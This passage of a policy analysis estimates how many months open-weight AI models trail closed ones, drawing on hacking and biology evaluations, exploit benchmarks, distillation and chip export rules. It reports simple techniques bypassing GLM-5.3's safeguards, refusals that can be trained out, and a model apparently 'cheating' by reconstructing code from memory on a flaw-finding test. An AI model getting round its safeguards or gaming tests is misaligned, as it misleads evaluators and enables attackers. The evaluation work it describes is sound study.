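The private tests are probably the better guide to misuse risk, because an attacker trying to break into a particular company faces a problem that no developer has trained the model on. Six to ten months is therefore a more sensible estimate of the general lag in the first half of 2026 than two to four months, although there is less evidence for it. If the same pattern holds for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its real lag is well over 64 days.

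As with Ergo, an average can hide differences between skills, and Mozilla lists some for the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for the best closed model, and had entered a public ranking for building web pages in first place. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which on the usual Elo scale means losing about 63% of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

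Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to using a single number mainly because of the same unevenness. He finds open models very far behind on a few unusual benchmarks but unexpectedly strong on many others. He expects them to struggle most with specialised work such as law, accounting and healthcare, though he thinks there is very little evidence on how open and closed models compare in those fields. The lag in a dangerous skill could also differ from the average. For example, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag for hacking than the four months Epoch AI found for general ability.

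All these estimates start from the day a closed model became public, though its developer had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Claude Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. If the February date is right, the lag counted from the end of training would be 289 days.

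Which starting date to use depends on who had access before release. The months between finishing a model and releasing it do little to help a hospital secure its network unless the developer lets security teams use the model during that time, in which case those months count as time to prepare.

### Past lags and the next match

A lag measured this way is the age of the closed models that today's open models have matched. A government considering a restriction needs to know when open models will match today's closed ones, and nobody can measure that yet.

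On December 3 the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released on November 9 and which scored 368 on the Progress Index. The best open model was still at 337, so open developers had gone 24 days without matching it. Their eventual lag could be 64 days like Kimi K3.1 Pro's, 175 days like Ergo's, or outside that range.

Counting only completed waits also leaves out the abilities that open models have not yet matched. A skill that open models are especially slow to match adds nothing to the average until one of them matches it, so the average can understate how far they trail.

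Forecasts of the lag based on trend lines can be badly wrong. The lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and in mid-2026 the AI company Doubleword drew a line through past lags and extended it to zero. This gave the date in the title of Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). Raschka published on that day and found the best open model 93 days behind. Raschka used a different index, but that probably doesn't explain a three-month gap.

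A range of past lags is safer to plan with than a trend or a single average. On public indexes in 2026, that range is roughly two to six months, but private tests suggest that a lag in the upper part of the range, or somewhat longer, is more likely.

### Whose lag the estimates measure

The studies based on the subtraction use the best open model from any country, which in 2023 and much of 2024 was often one of Meta's. The 71 days for Llama 3.1, for example, are how long one American company took to catch up with others, so they don't measure how far behind foreign developers were.

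The researchers who compared 17 benchmarks repeated their analysis with only Chinese open models. The results barely changed for the period since July 2024, but the Chinese models' lag was notably longer for earlier dates.

Most estimates from the second half of 2024 onward can stand in for a holdout lag, since most of them are based on Chinese models. They include the 9.8-month lag for DeepSeek V3, but that figure is doubtful because the index behind it uses today's hard tests, and yaroslavvb warns that its ordering of the oldest, lowest-scoring models is noisy. Cloutier and colleagues used tests from the time and found that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old.

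CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones directly, so its estimate needs no such correction. It found that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months. CAISI is part of the government that would impose the restriction, and its estimate leaves out France's Mistral, but of all these figures it comes closest to measuring what a restriction depends on.

### Converting months into ability

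How much an eight-month lag matters depends on how fast models improve. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures this using tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

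If an open model is L months behind and progress continues at that rate, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L / 3.6)

For a lag of four months, the factor is 2^1.11, or about 2.2. The table gives the factor for other lags and the time horizon an open model would have if the closed frontier were at 27 hours. The last column uses the slower doubling time of about seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

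| Lag | Factor at 3.6-month doubling | Open model's time horizon | Factor at 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 18 hours | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours | 2.0 |
| 10 months | 6.9 | 4 hours | 2.7 |

At the faster rate, a four-month lag leaves open models slightly further behind closed ones in ability than a seven-month lag did at the slower rate. Whether the lag is four months or seven also matters more than it used to. Anyone could download a model that handles about a day and a half of skilled work if the lag is four months, but only a single working day's worth if it is seven.

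The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In September, Mozilla did the same kind of conversion from a lag of 4.4 months and got a factor of only 1.74, using a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models that it had fitted to older METR data. With METR's November doubling time, the same lag gives a factor of 2.3. Mozilla also estimated that open models had a shorter doubling time than closed ones, and if that is right, no single factor will stay accurate for long.

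The time horizons are also uncertain. Even after METR (2026) revised its tests in January, the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, a larger factor than a four-month lag would produce. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The November figures come from newer and harder tasks, but the trend still depends somewhat on the mix of tasks METR chooses.

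METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that most jobs, unlike its tests, involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, and that models do worse on such tasks. Finding and exploiting a software flaw is fairly close to what METR tests, because the attacker can check whether the attack worked. Growing a virus in a laboratory is unlike those tests, so a factor of 2.2 or 3.8 is much less informative about biology.

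### When the ability reaches ordinary computers

The strongest open models need servers with expensive chips, so not everyone can run them at home. Smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics card are less capable, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that they match frontier performance within a year or less. Toner's rule of thumb for a high-end laptop is longer, at a couple of years, though a good graphics card is more powerful than most laptops.

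That finding is now more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the institute's work on the subject through the end of October 2026, has no update to it. Mozilla has more recent figures, but only in points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In September, the best model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best one for a single graphics processor was 23 points below.

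At METR's current rate, the length of tasks that models can do grows about tenfold in a year. If Epoch AI's finding still holds, someone limited to a home computer would have a model that can do tasks about a tenth as long as the best closed model can, or somewhat longer if the lag is under a year. But anyone able to rent a server can run the full-sized model on the day its weights come out. The extra months of delay affect only people who can't rent a server or don't want a hosting company to have a record of them.

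## Measuring the lag in hacking and biological ability

Because the lag differs between skills, a government worried about misuse needs tests of the dangerous ability itself. Suppose open models catch up within three months at office work but need eight months to learn to break into a company's network. A restriction could then delay their use in break-ins by up to eight months. The lag can also be shorter for hacking than for office work, if a developer trains an open model heavily on hacking. Several testers published results on hacking ability in 2026, but much less has been published on biology.

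### The British and American tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. It published its first estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

One was a set of 70 short tasks, which included finding and exploiting software flaws, taking programs apart to see how they work, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need:

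| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

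The other test was an attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released a little less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new, so DeepSeek lagged by at least seven months on this test.

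AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months is based on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag seems to have shortened.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, partly because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, either because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing during a long task. If it lost track, better software for planning and note-taking might help it continue, and anyone with the weights could add such software. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, and says it has probably underestimated them slightly.

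The simulated networks are also easier targets than a well-defended company. They have no active defenders or security tools, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alert. This makes it hard to say how much damage a model could do, but it matters less for measuring the lag, since open and closed models were tested on the same network.

The open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could afford about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus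 run, which could make up for some of the difference in skill.

The US government's testers at CAISI reached almost the same result for GLM-5.2. They rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, but put the model six months behind in overall ability. Epoch AI's estimates instead show a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) places the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, while Epoch AI's last estimate for general ability was four months. The two pairs of estimates cover different models and months, so they may both be right, but they mean that nobody can calculate the hacking lag by adding a fixed correction to the general one.

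### Kimi K3 and longer attacks

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The lag therefore depends on whether the threshold is succeeding once or succeeding reliably. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real company, though, the failed break-ins might well alert somebody.

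The security company Irregular has a harder set of multi-stage attack scenarios, in which a model must choose its own route and recover from mistakes. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of these scenarios. Kimi K3 also made progress on a separate set of open-ended research tasks against real software, but solved none of them.

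GLM-5.3 then completed 3 of the 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once each (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular says the same progression in closed models began with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to solve a scenario, Kimi K3 reached that point about seven months later, at the long end of AISI's range. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

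### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To break into a program, an attacker usually has to find a mistake in its code and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake to do harm. Models can be much better at one of these tasks than the other, and GLM-5.3 is the clearest example.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and postponed the release of its weights by two weeks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's own results. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, Mythos 5 (the model behind Claude Fable 5) 83.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. Going by CyberGym, the open model had caught up with a closed one less than three months old, but ExploitBench shows a wide gap.

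CyberGym has probably become too easy to separate the best models, so similar scores don't show that the models are equally good at finding flaws. All three scores are within a point of each other, and according to jc-aiwiki's notes on an Epoch AI article, the earlier Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturated the test in the spring.

Memorization also makes flaw-finding scores less trustworthy. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model had reconstructed code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed, but an attacker hunting for an undiscovered flaw has no clean copy to compare with. Irregular has seen closed models reconstruct code from memory too, so this may not distort the lag much.

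The exploit gap probably matters more for misuse than the gap in finding flaws. Attackers often don't have to find flaws themselves, because software companies publish details of flaws that many of their customers have not yet fixed. But someone still has to turn each flaw into a working attack.

ExploitBench measures that step with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw is worth up to 16 points, on a scale that runs from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run any code the attacker chooses. The results below come from three testers. A dash means there is no figure from that tester.

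| Model | Z.ai | CAISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | – | 21% to 24% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | – | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 41% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 57% | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 54% | About 61%, best of three tries | 52% |
| Mythos 5 | 78% | – | – |

GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score in two months. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that both use the same base model, so all of the improvement came from later training. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says that it developed faster than expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise hacking tasks to get better at finding flaws. A lag in hacking can evidently shrink a great deal without a new base model or a matching jump in general ability.

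### A mistake that hid the ability

The Japanese figure for GLM-5.3 depended heavily on the test settings, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 first scored 3.8%, far below the 17.5% of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute read the logs and found that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. When the testers changed three settings that governed how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, its score rose to 52.1%. The same changes raised GLM-5.2's score only to 21.0%.

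A less careful tester could have published the first number, and a government relying on it would have concluded that open models had become less capable. Such a mistake overstates the lag, as a badly configured host does. The Japanese institute similarly notes that failing to find an ability in an open-weight model under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because attackers can change the conditions.

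Its test may also exaggerate the danger because the exploits ran against V8 alone, without the protections that surround it in a real browser, and the model may have seen published analyses of the flaws during training. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, offer some evidence from a complete browser. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 apiece, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

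### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out by February 2026. In April, AISI saw two of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected security teams. The time open models took to match Mythos Preview is the best available evidence on whether big advances stay closed longer than small ones.

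Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits, into a single index. By jc-aiwiki's account, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. If open models had continued to trail that trend by four to seven months, they would have needed about 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, and so would not have reached its level until the spring of 2027.

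Claims of a match began much sooner. The headline of SecureWorld's *Alert* said in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 had just matched Mythos at finding bugs. But GLM-5.2 scored only 21% on exploits in CAISI's tests, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 came closer in July but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness.

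GLM-5.3 is a much stronger candidate. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., September 29, 2026) reports that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". It also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in warning about open ones, but it also built Mythos Preview and is well placed to compare GLM-5.3 with it. ExploitBench scores from other testers support Anthropic's claim. GLM-5.3 scores within a few points of Mythos Preview, or slightly above it if one accepts CAISI's best of three tries, and well ahead of GPT-5.5. By this measure, open-weight models took between four and five months to reach this ability, from April to the end of August.

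Some other evidence is less favourable to GLM-5.3. The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, is more cautious than Anthropic's own wording. An average score can also hide weakness on the hardest part of the job. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models AISI and CAISI tested in July averaged 20. The Japanese testers gave GLM-5.3 only one try at each flaw, so some of that difference may come from the method.

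Lee and Barry's index points to a longer wait too. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's weights came out was January or February, so on that reading the model had not reached Mythos Preview's level at all. (Counting back from their publication date in October would lead to March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview, but a lag normally runs to the open model's release.)

By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview at the average exploit-writing task, but probably not at the hardest exploits or across hacking as a whole. None of these tests covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. Even the partial match is evidence against relying on large jumps to provide long delays. Exploit writing accounts for much of what made Mythos Preview unusual, and one open developer nearly caught up in under half the time the trend implied.

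An American restriction could have delayed the open release of this ability by at most those four to five months, and only if an American developer had been ready to publish equally capable weights in April. If the release had been planned for mid-July, the delay would have been about six weeks. In September, CAISI, quoted by Fasano and colleagues, still rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, so there was no such American release to stop.

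### The evidence on biology

None of the hacking studies measures biological ability, and AISI warns that its results can't be applied to other fields. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a test with sensitive biology questions, but it measures whether the model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answers are right. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. Such results are useful for judging a chatbot but much less useful for judging open weights, because anyone can train the refusals out. A model that gives long, confident and wrong instructions would also do badly on this test, even though it might be harmless.

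CAISI's general science tests come a little closer to measuring ability. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91%, and GPT-5.5 scored 95%. On harder olympiad problems in the same subjects, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83%, a difference about twice the statistical error. Open models seem close behind in scientific knowledge, and closer than GLM-5.2 was in exploit writing. But only one of the three subjects is biology, and exam questions don't test whether a model can help somebody work out why their cell culture keeps dying.

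OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss in August 2025 are better evidence because they measured biological ability directly. The model did slightly better than other open models but worse than o3, which had been released almost four months earlier. This suggests that open-weight models were then at least about four months behind in biology, but the result is more than a year old.

Better estimates are hard to produce. A tester can check an exploit in minutes by running it. But to learn whether a model helps novices grow a virus, researchers have to recruit people, have them work in a laboratory with or without the model, and wait for the results. A careful trial can take longer than the lag it is meant to measure, and by then both the open and the closed model may be out of date. Tests of written troubleshooting advice are faster, but they don't show how much of the advice a beginner could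 carry out.

A government could use the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking as an estimate for biology, but it would have little reason to expect that estimate to be right. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking by training it on tasks that a computer can score. Laboratory work offers few such tasks, which might keep open models behind for longer. But if novices mostly lack knowledge that is already in textbooks and papers, open models may already have caught up in the ability that poses the danger.

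## Judging whether the lag will last

A restriction adopted now would apply to models that developers have not finished yet, so past lags are a good guide only if the conditions behind them continue. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. With no other information, a government could plan for a lag of about seven months and accept that it might be wrong by half a year.

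News in the autumn of 2026 was mixed on whether the lag would last. In October, 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg Intelligence report that the best Chinese models were 3% behind American ones in benchmark scores, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. In late November, people familiar with two of the leading Chinese developers told Reuters that the companies' next big models would probably be late.

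The 3% figure is a poor measure of the lag in months. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench ranking and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4, but a two-point difference can take a week or half a year to close. scaling01 gives a similar warning about Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and appeared to have caught up on many benchmarks, but it was 95 days behind on the Progress Index.

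The late-November reports are more useful for forecasting the lag because they concern its causes. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier partly by learning from American closed models and renting American chips abroad, and both became harder in 2026.

### Learning from closed models

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. For coding or hacking, an answer can include every step the stronger model took and every tool it used. The company that built the stronger model learned which methods work through expensive trial and error, while the developer copying it gets them for the price of using the service.

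Distillation does not require published weights, and it can begin on the day a closed model goes on sale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, describes how "transfer stations" get around limits on location and identity by passing requests on to American services while hiding where they came from. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

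In disclosures in February and June, Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies and counted about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). These figures come from a competitor, and the number of messages is a poor measure of how much a company learned. The first two disclosures attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and more than 28.8 million to Alibaba, but this does not mean that Alibaba gained 190 times as much. DeepSeek may also have relied on other companies' models. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for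 distillation.

The best available estimate of how much distillation shortens the lag comes from DeepSeek. The News International reports that in October its researchers put their lag behind the best American models at roughly three to six months, and thought it could grow to nine months if they completely lost access to distillation. Those figures imply that distillation shortens DeepSeek's lag by three to six months. The report is a second-hand account of an internal estimate, doesn't explain how the estimate was made, and covers only one company. But DeepSeek's researchers know what went into their models, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on competitors in private.

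Some well-placed people think distillation explains less than American officials claim. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who didn't think Kimi K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". Ball's remark is more credible because his employer is one of the companies complaining about distillation. Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect, and says changes in training methods are making distillation less important. SCSP, which wants a crackdown, concedes that benchmark data can't show how much of the gains came from China's own engineering and how much from copying.

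These views conflict less than they seem. Kimi K3 could be mostly Moonshot's own work and still have arrived a few months sooner because of distillation. But if Lambert is right about the trend, an estimate from October 2026 will overstate the effect of a cutoff in late 2027.

A complete cutoff of distillation also looks unlikely, because every company selling a strong closed model would have to block it, and each has customers it doesn't want to annoy with identity checks. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that Chinese developers turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. Published American weights would be another way around the block if they were stronger than Chinese ones, since a developer can query a downloaded model as often as it likes without opening an account. In that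 case, a restriction on weights would help keep the other defences working.

### Renting chips abroad

American export controls have limited the advanced chips that Chinese companies can import, but these companies could rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department announced a rule against such rentals on November 15, 2026, and put it into effect four days later. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

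Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure the export rules use to add up different chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) converts that to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. This is low compared with Toner's example of a frontier cluster, which had hundreds of thousands of chips. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a training run between linked buildings.

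Data centres that already provide this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned.

Reuters and The Information did the original reporting on the new rule's effects. The Business Times carried the Reuters story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them said that better defences against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new rule could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months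 to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. KIberblick estimates that Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. It also cites The Information's reporting that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

GLM-5.5 was therefore late before the chip rule could have had much effect. The claim that the rule will add to the delay is still a prediction, and it comes from people in an industry that would like the rule relaxed. Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, and says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size. If that is true, the absence of the flagship GLM-5.5 may not matter much.

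A doubled interval between releases doesn't double the lag, either. Suppose closed models improve steadily and a single foreign developer publishes a new model every *I* months, each one *L* months behind the frontier on the day it comes out. Because each release passes several levels of ability at once, the lag runs from *L* months at the top level to nearly *L* + *I* at the lowest new one. Across all of them,

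average lag = L + I / 2

If *L* is two months, the average lag is five months when releases are six months apart and eight months when they are twelve months apart. Moonshot's slower schedule would therefore add about three months, assuming that no other developer published in between and that having less computing power did not make Moonshot's models weaker. Releases from other developers would make the actual increase smaller, and weaker Moonshot models would make it larger.

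There is a reasonable case that the rule will do less than this. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap and may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet those two companies remained competitive by using their computing power more efficiently.

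But nobody knows how close Chinese models would have come without the controls, and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad for most of that time. The gap also narrowed and then widened. According to SCSP's readings from Epoch AI's index, it was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The new rule is a better test of whether computing power matters, but the results will take a while, because a model published in January may have finished training before the rule took effect.

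Over several years, Chinese chip factories could make the rule irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes catching up in chip production, from very far behind, as part of a Chinese "fast follow" strategy. The Chinese government already accepts some delay in AI development to build up its chip industry. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, when Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials discouraged developers from buying it so that they would use domestic chips, even though the H200 was better.

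### When Chinese developers hold back

A foreign model ends the delay only when its developer publishes the weights, and Chinese developers have started to wait a little before doing so. Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3 to do safety work, but that was too short to make the model's safeguards hold against Anthropic's tests. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and scheduled the release of its weights for July 27. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights 12 days later. These waits of 11 days to two weeks are a small part of a lag of several months.

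Changing what the model learns could matter more. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skill back in. Later training alone produced GLM-5.3's jump in exploit writing, although a well-equipped company did that work.

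Removing the material still delays the release of a dangerous model. If 90% on that test marked a dangerous level, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have reached it in November without the filtering. The delay lasts until the least cautious capable developer publishes a model that reaches that level, so Moonshot's restraint helps only as long as Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and France's Mistral don't publish one.

The Chinese government could restrain all the Chinese companies at once. On October 16 two ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to move the technology abroad, for instance by putting a model on foreign servers, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Open-source releases would get a licence automatically.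 By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The ministries took comments until November 15, so the final text may differ.

As drafted, the controls would add some paperwork and almost no delay. They would matter if officials later made the licence for open releases depend on a review. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks the government is showing that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not cutting it off now. The government hardly needed a new rule to show this because, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, it could already stop a company from releasing weights by legal or other means. Webster adds that the government evidently found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

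Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the Chinese government to restrict the publication of model weights, because it watches the domestic internet closely and the strongest models can require millions of dollars of hardware. He thinks it is entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests will lead it to do so. For now, publishing wins foreign users and goodwill, and it suits companies that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. The American chip rule may therefore slow the training of Chinese models while giving their developers another reason to publish the ones they finish.

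### The fear of letting other countries catch up

A restriction on publishing weights would leave every American company free to train the strongest model it can and sell access to it. Opponents often argue that Chinese companies will catch up if American ones hold back, but that argument confuses restricting the release of weights with restricting development. The most capable American models are already closed, so their lead over Chinese models would stay about the same, and it might grow slightly if foreign developers lost American weights to study. American companies could lose their place among open models. However, by Graylin and Rosenwasser's figures, Chinese open models had already reached about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, with no American restriction on weights in force.

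The argument is much stronger against slowing down training. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say that people considering such a slowdown should ask how large the gap would become, since today's gap depends on American progress. They divide Chinese AI ability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes.

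Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and could maintain half their current pace using only domestic resources. If American developers stopped for six months, the gap would shrink to three months. If the Chinese developers could maintain their full pace alone, they would catch up. They could also keep distilling the American models already on sale, which would speed them up until they had learned what they could from those models. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may matter a lot and looks comparatively easy to fix. *America First*, an online essay that discusses how much Kimi K3 owes to American models, concludes that slowing American AI would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

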